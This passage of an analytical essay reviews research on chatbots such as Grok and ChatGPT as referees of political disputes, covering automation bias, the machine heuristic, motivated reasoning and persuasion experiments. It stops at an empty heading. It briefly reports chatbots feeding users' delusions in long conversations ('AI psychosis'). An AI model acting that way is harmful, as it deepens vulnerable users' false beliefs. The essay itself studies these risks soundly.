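*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) offers striking evidence for the claim that an assistant has no face to save. The study collected 100 replies that corrected false claims about elections, vaccines, climate change, immigrant crime and mass shootings. Users wrote 50 of the corrections in their own words and made the other 50 through Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the user, while none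 of the Grok corrections had.

Chance can't explain a difference that large. The true rate for Grok may not be zero, since a rate of 6% would still produce no attacks in 50 cases about one time in twenty. But it is surely well below 72% for corrections like these. However, the users chose how to make the correction, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect how people respond.

Somebody who writes "this is a lie, and you know it" will attract more abuse than somebody who writes "@grok is this true?". Caramancion counted the second kind of post as a correction through Grok, even though its author hasn't contradicted anyone yet. People who prefer to ask may also be more polite in general, or may post where fewer people are watching. Ten corrections of each type per topic are too few to compare ones that are similar in tone, audience and topic and differ only in the use of Grok.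 A better test would randomly assign people who were about to correct a post to do so either directly or through Grok.

Caramancion also doesn't say whether he excluded Grok's own replies. He included only corrections that had received at least one reply, and Grok usually replies when a user tags it. If he counted those replies, some of the Grok corrections may have had no human response. He reports no second coder to check his judgement of what counted as an attack.

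He also counted only attacks on the user. Mei and colleagues saw people turn on Grok and call it Musk's mouthpiece, and he would not have counted those attacks. Some of the hostility may therefore have shifted from the user to the chatbot. That would still help the user and might encourage more people to correct falsehoods, but it would not mean that opponents had accepted the chatbot's answer.

Caramancion himself says that his data can't establish cause. The result is a good reason to run the experiment.

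### When a chatbot contradicts its sponsor

People who want to show that an assistant is independent like to quote it contradicting its owner. The best example so far comes from the US government. On 29 September 2026, Trump launched America.gov, where a chatbot answers questions about federal services and information. The chatbot runs on Gemini and Grok, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026).

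The America.gov chatbot began contradicting the president on its first day. In *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, Weissert (2026) lists answers saying that widespread fraud did not change the 2020 result, that the constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming is largely due to human emissions. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, posted a screenshot of the answer about Biden's victory and wrote, "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration" (The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026).

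The chatbot's answer that Biden won in 2020 is better evidence of independence than Claude's criticism of the AI industry in the Sanders interview, because the answer embarrassed the people who had just launched the chatbot. The White House would hardly have dictated that answer, so something other than the president's wishes determined it on that day and that question.

A chatbot that contradicts the people who run it can still be biased or unreliable. Its answer about the 2020 election was correct, but we know that from the audits and recounts, which anyone could have cited before America.gov existed. Because the facts there are well documented, the answer is also weak evidence of how the chatbot would handle a question on which the evidence is mixed.

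The chatbot's independence was also inconsistent. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began refusing "political questions" from the Associated Press, including whether he had been impeached. The next morning, Lotz got a refusal when she asked who won the 2020 election, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer Biden. By that afternoon, Lotz was getting the same answer. Meanwhile, the chatbot continued to contradict Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

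Nobody has established the cause of the refusals, although the headline on Weissert's story attributes them to the White House. David Nesting, a former government technology official, told Lotz that the question might be on the borderline of what the models treat as too political, so whether they answer it is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle it differently, or the site might be reusing stored answers. Outsiders can't tell, because the government has not published the chatbot's instructions. Whoever runs the site can change those instructions at any time, whereas a judge who rules against the government keeps her job, which makes her independence worth more.

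The answers people hear about are also unlikely to be representative. The press has little reason to report that a government chatbot agreed with the government, and Schiff had no reason to post answers that suited Trump. An initial analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted in The Straits Times, is more useful than any screenshot. It found that the chatbot generally followed government records even when they contradicted the administration. That supports the view that the chatbot was faithful to the records, though an administration has much control over what its agencies publish.

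### Private conversations and public quarrels

The main objection to the referee argument is that its best evidence comes from private conversations. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a person explains to an AI why they hold a belief, reads a reply to those reasons, and rates the belief on a slider that nobody else will see. On X, an opponent usually asks Grok the question, so the answer may not address the reasons of the person it contradicts. Accepting the answer also means admitting defeat to the opponent in front of other people.

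Some of the experimental results weaken this objection. Belief fell just as much when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. A single message produced most of the drop, which matters because Grok often replies only once. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, the conversation still lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did.

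But the debate was with the AI, and losing to a program in private isn't embarrassing. None of these experiments included a human opponent. In a separate survey experiment on fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, which was closer to the situation on X, people's reactions depended on their party.

The experiments also did not test the hardest part of refereeing, which is working out who is right, or whether either side is. Participants named the conspiracy theory themselves, but the researchers had already told the AI to argue against whatever they named. How often an assistant agrees with professional fact-checkers is a separate question. Costello and colleagues therefore show what a well-informed advocate can do once someone has assigned it the correct side.

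Supporters could reply that public arguments matter less than they seem to. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of what users did in political conversations with AI. If most people consult assistants in private, and most of them end up slightly better informed, the public may come to share more facts even if nobody concedes an argument on X.

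That hope is reasonable and better supported than the claim that Grok settles arguments, but it depends on private conversations correcting people more often than they indulge them. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) mentions a worrying counterexample, "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a user's delusions. The experiments don't show how common this is, because the researchers had told the AI what to argue for or kept the sessions short. Someone who talks to an assistant alone for months has no such supervision and no opponent to object.

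## The case that people trust machines too readily

The worry that people trust machines too readily comes largely from aviation. By the 1990s, computers on airliners calculated routes, monitored systems for faults and did much of the flying. This generally reduced human error, as airlines and regulators had hoped, but it also let pilots make a new kind of mistake by relying on a computer that was wrong. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called this automation bias and distinguished two errors. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. In a *commission error*, someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contradictory information.

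Both errors can happen in an argument on X. Suppose a user asks Grok about a video of a missile strike, and Grok describes the damage but doesn't mention that the footage is three years old. If everyone in the thread then treats the footage as new, they have made an omission error. Now suppose the footage is new, but Grok says it is old. People make a commission error if they repeat this when the original upload from that morning is one click away.

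### The flight simulator experiments

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button when the plane passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the map and gauges were always right.

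The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions at six other points, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six. The students could have avoided all of these errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They trusted it too readily only in that they skipped easy checks that would have caught its errors. The same could be true of chatbots. Somebody who believes everything Grok posts may make avoidable mistakes and still be better informed than somebody who believes everything their own party posts.

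The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was about 94%. So people can sincerely say they are sceptical of a machine and still repeat its mistakes.

In a second experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. They made no fewer errors of either kind when they had a partner, were told that they must check every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" added to each one. Students who were taught about the two errors beforehand followed wrong instructions an average of 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching made no difference to how many events they missed.

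The result for pairs is a reason to doubt that somebody in a thread with many readers will notice when Grok is wrong. But the two members of a crew want the same thing, while in a political argument at least one reader usually wants the chatbot to be wrong and so has a good reason to look for errors.

Trained pilots are also vulnerable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them opportunities to make both errors. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing signs they had expected but that were not there. If chatbot users do this too, some of those who say they checked Grok's sources will sincerely believe they did when they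 did not.

### Why people stop checking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They connected automation bias with *complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator busy with a joystick checks the gauges less often, especially if an automated system seems to be monitoring them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias depends on attention in much the same way and affects experts as well as beginners.

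Their account includes other causes besides attention. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort, and they tend to credit automated aids with better powers of analysis than their own. They may also treat the aid as a colleague and do less themselves, as people often do in groups. Skitka's first experiment has some evidence for this. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). But they answered the question after the flights, so perhaps those who had relied on the aid were simply describing what they had done.

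People also go along with automation when they trust it more than their own judgement, according to 1992 work by John Lee and Neville Moray cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology. Someone who has never thought about tariffs may therefore accept a chatbot's answer on them more quickly than someone who has argued about them for years.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti note an earlier finding that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its output is hard to verify. A person can check a gauge at a glance, but checking what a governor did to his state's debt could take an afternoon. If this finding carries over, unchecked trust should be more common with political claims than it was in the cockpit.

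Romeo and Conti's review covered 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that giving users an explanation of the AI's advice often fails to improve their decisions. Explanations that are very technical or too simple may even strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced people who know little about AI. Getting users to put more effort into checking the advice did seem to help. Because they included only studies about over-reliance, their review is a better guide to why it happens than to how common it is.

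*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls automation bias "weak" when people follow a system without consulting evidence that is easily available, and "strong" when they follow it despite knowing of evidence against it. A user who pastes Grok's answer without opening its links shows the weak form. If an opponent then posts a court ruling that contradicts Grok, and the user replies that Grok has already settled the matter, that looks like the strong form. But it could also be ordinary stubbornness, since a partisan will defend an answer they like whatever its source.

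### Evidence from medicine

Medicine is a good place to measure automation bias, because many cases have a known diagnosis. Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of 74 studies, summarised in Ethical Psychology (2026), found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise the number to about 25.

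Some experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

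These figures probably overstate the harm, because they compare good advice with bad advice. Without an unaided group, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from bad advice misleading people rather than good advice helping them. Still, it would be surprising if radiologists who get about 80% right with good advice got only 20% right with none.

More recent studies involve chatbots. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice shown to one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, just as X users are free to ignore Grok, and they had more training in chatbots' weaknesses than most X users.

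In a trial with 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to *From model failure to system harm*. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence for automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025.

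But people also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants got advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, and about two thirds of those overrides were mistakes. That means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. They were right to accept or reject the advice in about 64% of trials, so they would have done better by accepting all of it.

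Trusting machines too readily is only half of the problem. These participants were a little more likely to reject wrong advice than correct advice, but the difference was far too small to make their scepticism worthwhile. Telling them to be more sceptical in general might well have made their decisions worse.

### The machine heuristic

People also have beliefs about machines before they have used a particular one. In 2008, S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, described the machine heuristic as part of a theory of how people judge information online. When a cue such as a label, a robot icon or a mechanical tone shows readers that the source is a machine, they recall a stereotype of machines as precise and free of personal motives, and apply it to the message without much thought. A reply from an account everybody knows is a chatbot gives the same signal.

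Researchers measure the machine heuristic by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "machines are more objective than humans". They test its effect by keeping the content the same and changing only the apparent source. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people book a flight through an agent that asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to an agent presented as a machine than to one presented as a human, and the difference came from those who already believed strongly that machines are trustworthy. The study was about privacy, so it doesn't show that people believe what machines tell them about politics.

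The stereotype also has an unflattering side, the belief that machines lack human judgement and can't understand a situation the way a person can. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this the negative machine heuristic. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, they tested both beliefs using fact-checks of social media posts, the setting most relevant here.

The researchers showed 291 American adults simulated posts with headlines of varying credibility. They told some participants that an AI had checked the posts and others that human fact-checkers had. When a post was marked false, participants saw an explanation based on contradictory evidence, an explanation based on suspicious wording, or no explanation.

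Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes a study in which participants who saw the AI as objective and precise trusted it more, while those who saw it as lacking human judgement trusted it less. These beliefs offset each other, so people trusted the AI and human fact-checkers about equally overall. Liao suggests that this is why earlier comparisons of the two gave such inconsistent results. Participants thought AI was good at spotting telltale signs in a text and that humans were better at piecing together evidence from several sources.

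Participants doubted the machine's judgement more often when its fact-check relied on evidence than when it relied on wording, although they understood the evidence-based explanations better. This is a problem for the simple claim that people defer to Grok because it is a machine, since people who ask Grok whether a post is true usually want a fact-check based on evidence.

The finding of equal trust doesn't rule out a moderate preference for either checker, because the 291 participants were split into six groups of only about 48 each. The average also hides differences between people. If half the readers of a thread think machines are objective and the other half think they are clueless, their average opinion of Grok will be neutral, but many of them will still believe its answers.

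### Tasks that seem objective

Researchers call it *algorithm appreciation* when people give more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm, and *algorithm aversion* when people avoid an algorithm even when it does better than a person. There is good experimental evidence for both.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become, and then gave them advice. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own estimate, and professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite reaction. Participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes while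 forecasting were less willing to rely on it, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative.

Grok's public blunders don't seem to have driven people away, even though the forecasting experiments suggest they might have. The daily number of fact-check requests has probably grown since 2025. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the experiments learned the right answer and could see each mistake. Someone who asks Grok about a war may never find out that it was wrong, or may hear it only from an opponent they don't believe.

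In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data. Describing a task so that it seemed more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it.

The wording of a political question may have the same effect. Few people would accept a machine's ruling on whether a governor is a good man, but many more might accept its "fact-check" of the claim that he betrayed his voters. The answer depends on a value judgement about what counts as betrayal, which the "fact-check" label can make look like a matter of fact. The Nigerian user's use of "strictly" may have done the same for a choice between presidential candidates.

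None of these experimenters asked people to judge a political dispute, so this last step is an extrapolation. Researchers could easily test it by showing people the same chatbot answer under the questions "Is this true?" and "What do you think of this?" and comparing how convincing they find each version.

### When an AI rates political news

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with politics. The researchers gave 124 Americans three short news items each and asked them to judge whether each item leaned left, leaned right or was in the centre, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then saw GPT-4o's label for each item, with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in three points, and answered again.

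Participants expressed disagreement with the AI in only 8% of their written comments, but their final labels differed from the AI's in about 28% of cases. The researchers counted 32 of the 372 comments as disagreement and 186, exactly half, as containing no reaction to the AI. The 8% figure therefore greatly understates how often participants rejected the AI's judgement.

Participants initially disagreed with the AI in 144 cases and switched to its label in 42 of them. Only three of the 228 answers that began in agreement ended in disagreement. Participants who initially disagreed switched in 32 of 76 cases (42%) after reading the longer explanation, compared with 10 of 68 (15%) after the short one. GPT-4o sometimes gave the same item different labels in the two versions, but the difference in switching rates remained when the researchers left those items out.

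The AI's accuracy didn't justify this influence. Wang and colleagues compared the labels with ratings of each publisher's politics by the media-monitoring company AllSides. These ratings can't settle whether the label on any one item is correct, but they give a rough measure of accuracy. The AI's labels matched the ratings 49% of the time, and the participants' own labels matched 47% of the time. After participants saw the AI's labels, their match rate was still 47%, because the AI led them away from the AllSides rating about as often as towards it.

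Participants' average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, and by the same amount whether or not the AI matched the publisher's rating. They also agreed with each other more, but came no closer to the outside ratings. This should worry people who hope that chatbots will restore a shared set of facts.

Some of the extra confidence may have come from reading the item a second time, since no group reread it without the AI. The sample included 68 Democrats but only 21 Republicans, too few to say much about how Republicans respond.

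Surveys of trust are weaker evidence than they seem. Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' survey who used chatbots for political information thought they were accurate, but people who distrusted chatbots had mostly not used them. Comparing these users' trust with the whole public's trust in journalists or politicians would make chatbots seem more trusted by comparison than they are, because the public includes many people who avoid the news. A fair comparison would ask the same people about the same claim and vary who made it. Even that could understate reliance, because Skitka's students show that people can rely on a machine more than their opinion of it would suggest.

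### What this predicts for political arguments

If automation bias works on social media as it does in a simulator, people are likely to check less once a chatbot has answered. They would be less likely to open the original source or post evidence of their own, and they would overlook whatever the answer leaves out. Researchers could test this by giving people the same thread with and without a chatbot's answer and counting how many open the linked article. The prediction would fail if the answer made people curious and more of them opened the article.

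Attention theory predicts that people will also defer more when they are in a hurry or doing several things at once. During a war or on election night, a user may have only a few minutes to judge dozens of alarming posts. But the evidence on time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that its effect may depend on the task. Social media also differs from a cockpit because users can nearly always wait, even when a reply feels urgent.

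People are likely to give confident, fluent and detailed answers more weight than they deserve. Wang and colleagues' results support this for detail, since longer explanations swayed more people even though the AI was a poor judge. The idea is plausible for fluency but less well tested. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether an AI's assured language makes automation bias worse. If it does, people could believe a polished wrong answer over a clumsy right one, and how an assistant expresses doubt would matter a great deal.

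Finally, people should feel less responsible for a claim when they can attribute it to a machine. The posts that Paisana and colleagues called argument by proxy seem to fit this pattern, such as when a user asks Grok to name the country's biggest liar. A stronger test would compare people who quoted a chatbot's false answer with people who made the same claim themselves, after the claim is shown to be false. If the people who quoted the chatbot have shifted responsibility to it, they should be slower to delete or correct their posts and more likely to say that the error was Grok's.

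Mosier and colleagues tried to change pilots' behaviour by making them accountable and failed, which suggests that excessive trust in machines could be hard to fix from outside. If a platform put users' names prominently beside every chatbot answer they shared, it might make little difference.

### Where the inference is weak

Nearly all of these studies use tasks with a known right answer, such as whether a gauge is in the red, so researchers can tell when somebody trusted a machine too much. Some political claims also have a known answer, such as the rumour that Trump had died in office. But nobody can count how many people were wrong to believe Grok's answer that Peter Obi has a narrow edge over his rivals. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own study and don't describe agreement with the AI as over-reliance.

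The participants also had no preferred answer. A student in a simulator doesn't mind which gauge goes into the red, and a radiologist has no reason to hope for one diagnosis over another. People in a political argument usually know what they want the answer to be, so they may check an unwelcome answer very carefully and accept a welcome one without checking it. Even in Wang and colleagues' study, participants were labelling news items and had no position to defend.

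Laboratory studies also differ from arguments on X in that the person who receives the advice has to make the decision. On X, one person often asks the question and then uses the answer against an opponent who never wanted it. The opponent already has an opinion, and Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms is weaker when the alternative is their own judgement. The person who asked may not be deferring to Grok either, since they might have ignored its answer if it had disagreed with them.

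The theory probably applies best to bystanders, such as someone with no strong view on a trade deal who scrolls past a quarrel about it and sees that Grok has answered. Much like Skitka's students, bystanders are busy, have an answer in front of them and would have to make an effort to check it. But they are also the hardest people to study, because those who read an answer, believe it and move on leave no reply for researchers to collect.

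## The case that people accept the answers that suit them

Many of the people who bring a chatbot into a political argument already have a side, though bystanders may defer to it. On the third view, these people treat its answer as partisans treat a newspaper article or a court ruling, quoting it when it helps them and calling the source biased when it doesn't. If so, the chatbot has little authority of its own.

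This view fits some behaviour that over-trust doesn't explain well. In Mei and colleagues' sample, self-described patriotic conservatives often enlisted Grok as an advocate, but they were also among the most likely to argue with it. If they simply deferred to machines, they would have little reason to argue with Grok.

People can also select answers before anyone else sees them. When they ask in a private window, they can reword the question, try another assistant, or say nothing about an unhelpful answer. Somebody who instead tags Grok in public under an opponent's post runs a serious risk that its answer will support the opponent. Among the 24,439 questioned posts for which Wack and Warren had an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, and gave a mixed verdict or declined to give one on the rest.

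### Motivated reasoning and selective adherence

Psychologists use the term *motivated reasoning* when the conclusion a person wants to reach affects how they look for and weigh evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people feel free to reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons that seem good enough. A supporter of rent control who reads that it reduces the supply of housing will look for flaws in the research, but may not ask how anyone measured the effect when they read that it keeps families in their homes.

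People who accept the answers that suit them will find a chatbot useful because it can produce respectable-sounding reasons for many positions within seconds. Its unwelcome answers are also easy to dismiss, since people know that chatbots make mistakes and that companies adjust them.

*Selective adherence* is the habit of following automated advice when it matches what one already believes and ignoring it when it doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested it against automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice despite contrary evidence. They asked people to assess teachers and gave them a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants thought the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants gave the algorithm's predictions no more weight than the human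 expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias.

Another experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, so the advice gave them a reason to act on a prejudice they already held. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human.

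Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence when they repeated the design with civil servants, though the earlier results are often cited as evidence about officials. *‘Just like I thought’* provides better evidence about officials. It describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

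An officer's intuition may be well informed, though, and it is often sensible to be more sceptical of a surprising answer than of an expected one. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a claim is false, and a chatbot they think is right 80% of the time calls it true. Out of 1,000 claims they doubted this much, they would expect 50 to be true, and the chatbot would call 40 of those true. The other 950 would be false, and the chatbot would call 190 of those true. So 40 of the 230 claims that the chatbot called true, or about 17%, would be true.

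That person should still reject the claim, though less firmly than before. Someone who started out undecided should now be 80% sure the claim is true. Both have reasoned correctly from the same answer and the same opinion of the chatbot, and they still disagree. Rejecting an unwelcome answer is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning. It would be stronger evidence if the person didn't become any less sure of their view, or if they rated the chatbot as reliable before the answer and worthless after it.

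### An argument with Grok about the 2020 election

An exchange from July 2026 shows how a committed partisan can respond to an unwelcome answer. In a televised address on election security on 16 July, Trump presented declassified documents and accused China of stealing American voter files. David Freeman, a conservative commentator who posts on X as Gunther Eagleman to more than 1.5 million followers, pressed Grok to change its answer about the 2020 election. Raw Story's *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

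Grok told Freeman that states had certified the results, Congress had affirmed them, and courts had largely rejected the challenges for lack of evidence. "Speeches don't rewrite certified history," it added. Freeman replied that the 2020 election was stolen. When Grok repeated its reasons, he asked whether Mike Pence, Trump's vice-president at the time, had helped cover up the theft. Grok said no, citing recounts, audits and more than 60 court cases. Freeman called Pence a traitor, and Grok disagreed with that too.

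In the posts that Raw Story quotes, Freeman never disputes a court ruling or a recount. He restates his conclusion and then makes a new accusation that assumes it. Even Trump had not repeated his claim that he won in 2020 in the speech. Freeman seems to have wanted Grok's answer to support his conclusion, and he apparently did not change his mind when it didn't.

However, the exchange shows only half of the pattern of selective use, because Raw Story gives no example of Freeman citing Grok approvingly when it agreed with him. He was also performing for a large audience, so his posts may not reflect his private beliefs.

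The article itself fits the theory rather well. Raw Story, a left-leaning site, reported that Freeman had "lost a debate" to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The site probably would not have declared a Democrat the loser if Grok had said the election was stolen.

### How the predictions differ

If people over-trust machines, telling them that a message comes from a machine should make them more likely to accept it, whichever side it favours. If they use chatbots selectively, acceptance should depend on how well the answer and the chatbot's brand match their politics. A Republican would be more likely to accept a pro-Republican answer than an anti-Republican one, and more likely to accept either from a chatbot that seems friendly to Republicans.

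An ideal experiment would show people identical answers and randomly vary whether the answer pleases them, whether it is attributed to a human or a chatbot, and which chatbot is named. If people over-trust chatbots, the chatbot label should make them more likely to accept the answer in every case. If they use chatbots selectively, the label should raise acceptance for some combinations and lower it for others.

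A third possibility is that people respond mainly to the content of the answers, as they seem to have done in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories. A large change of belief after talking with a chatbot therefore does not prove over-trust, although it counts against the idea that people never accept unwelcome answers.

### When people hear that ChatGPT is against them

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how a chatbot's political reputation affects its ability to persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a job taken by an immigrant means one less job for a citizen. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told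 the model to persuade the participant of the economists' view without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. One screen gave no information. Another gave a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. To strengthen the warning for one of these groups, the researchers added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other side.

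All the facts about Altman were true. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party on economic policy. Choosing the facts carefully was enough to present the same company as an enemy of either party.

The researchers measured agreement with the mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4, before and after the conversation.

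| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 |
| Warning that ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same kind of warning, with facts and a photograph of Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. It also made people less likely to abandon the mistaken belief completely. Among those who had held it strongly, 22.1% abandoned it after the warning, compared with 34.4% of those who had seen no information. The photograph and the donations seem to have added little to the statement that ChatGPT was on the other side.

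The general warning had an effect of only 0.017 standard deviations, far too small to distinguish from zero, according to DiGiuseppe and Robison's supplementary results. The partisan warnings had effects of 0.175 and 0.223. People evidently minded being warned about bias only when they were told the chatbot was biased against them. This is the experiment's best evidence for selective use, although the general warning was also milder because it mentioned efforts to correct the bias.

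People who had seen the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more. The researchers measured arguing by having another AI model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative. They had thought that people might lose interest or dismiss the chatbot's evidence, but found little sign of either. Their measure of dismissiveness was less reliable than their measure of arguing, so it may have missed some. Motivated reasoning would lead people to argue harder, but arguing harder could also be a reasonable response to having just been told that a source is slanted.

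Even after the strongest warning, people moved 72% as far as those who had seen no information. They had just read that ChatGPT favoured their opponents, yet they still moved towards its position when it told them they were wrong. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of selective use, as is the finding that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief was associated with the participant's own party. The chatbot's reputation mattered, but people didn't seem especially protective of their party's doctrines.

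No group in the experiment read that ChatGPT favoured its own party. If people accept the answers that suit them, such a group should be at least as easy to persuade as those who saw no information. If people distrust any slanted source, the group should be harder to persuade, even though the slant favours their side. Adding this group would separate the two explanations.

No participants read that ChatGPT was neutral, so DiGiuseppe and Robison measured the harm from a hostile reputation but not the benefit of a neutral one. Most people who saw no information had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so they were not necessarily treating it as an impartial judge. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of a user writing "even Grok, which has no side, agrees with me."

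The warnings worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats, as far as a sample of this size can show. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. Politicians who attack an assistant's neutrality, even in a single paragraph, may therefore make it less useful for correcting their own supporters.

### Grok, Perplexity and partisan bots

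The brand also mattered when Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. Reading the fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

A general faith in machines doesn't easily explain this, since both assistants are machines. A likely reason is that Grok has a famous owner with well-known politics, while many people have no opinion about Perplexity. If so, Perplexity may lose its advantage once a politician attacks it. The abstract that Rand circulated in February 2026 doesn't give effect sizes, so the split over Grok could range from a mild difference in enthusiasm to rejection by one side.

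He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but they searched different news sites and had instructions to reflect different ideologies. Participants could see the kind of outlet each bot relied on, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-wing bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-wing one. They rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a bot about each headline, and then rated their trust again.

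In one of the two experiments, 293 people chose which bot to use, and 88.8% of liberals picked the left-wing bot while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. So most people went to their own side for a fact-check, as selective use predicts, but more than a third of conservatives didn't. They may have thought the other bot had better sources, or been curious about what it would say.

In the other experiment, 412 people had to use both bots. Their trust in a headline rose by an average of 0.93 points when a bot correctly called it true and fell by 0.78 when a bot correctly called it false. These changes depended little on whether the bot shared the participant's politics. The main exception was that trust in true but politically uncomfortable headlines rose less when the bot confirming them seemed to be from the other side than when it seemed moderate. For false headlines, the bot's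 politics made no detectable difference.

This suggests that people choose a source by its politics but still listen to its answer. If a partisan isn't persuaded by the other side's chatbot, the reason may be that they never consulted it.

When a bot called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline also fell, by about a point in both experiments, roughly as far as a correct answer would have raised it. That looks like over-trust, but the experiments can't show that the effect came from the source being a machine, because they had no human fact-checker for comparison. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without consulting a bot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because the experimenters plainly expected them to consider the answer.

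### The same message with a different label

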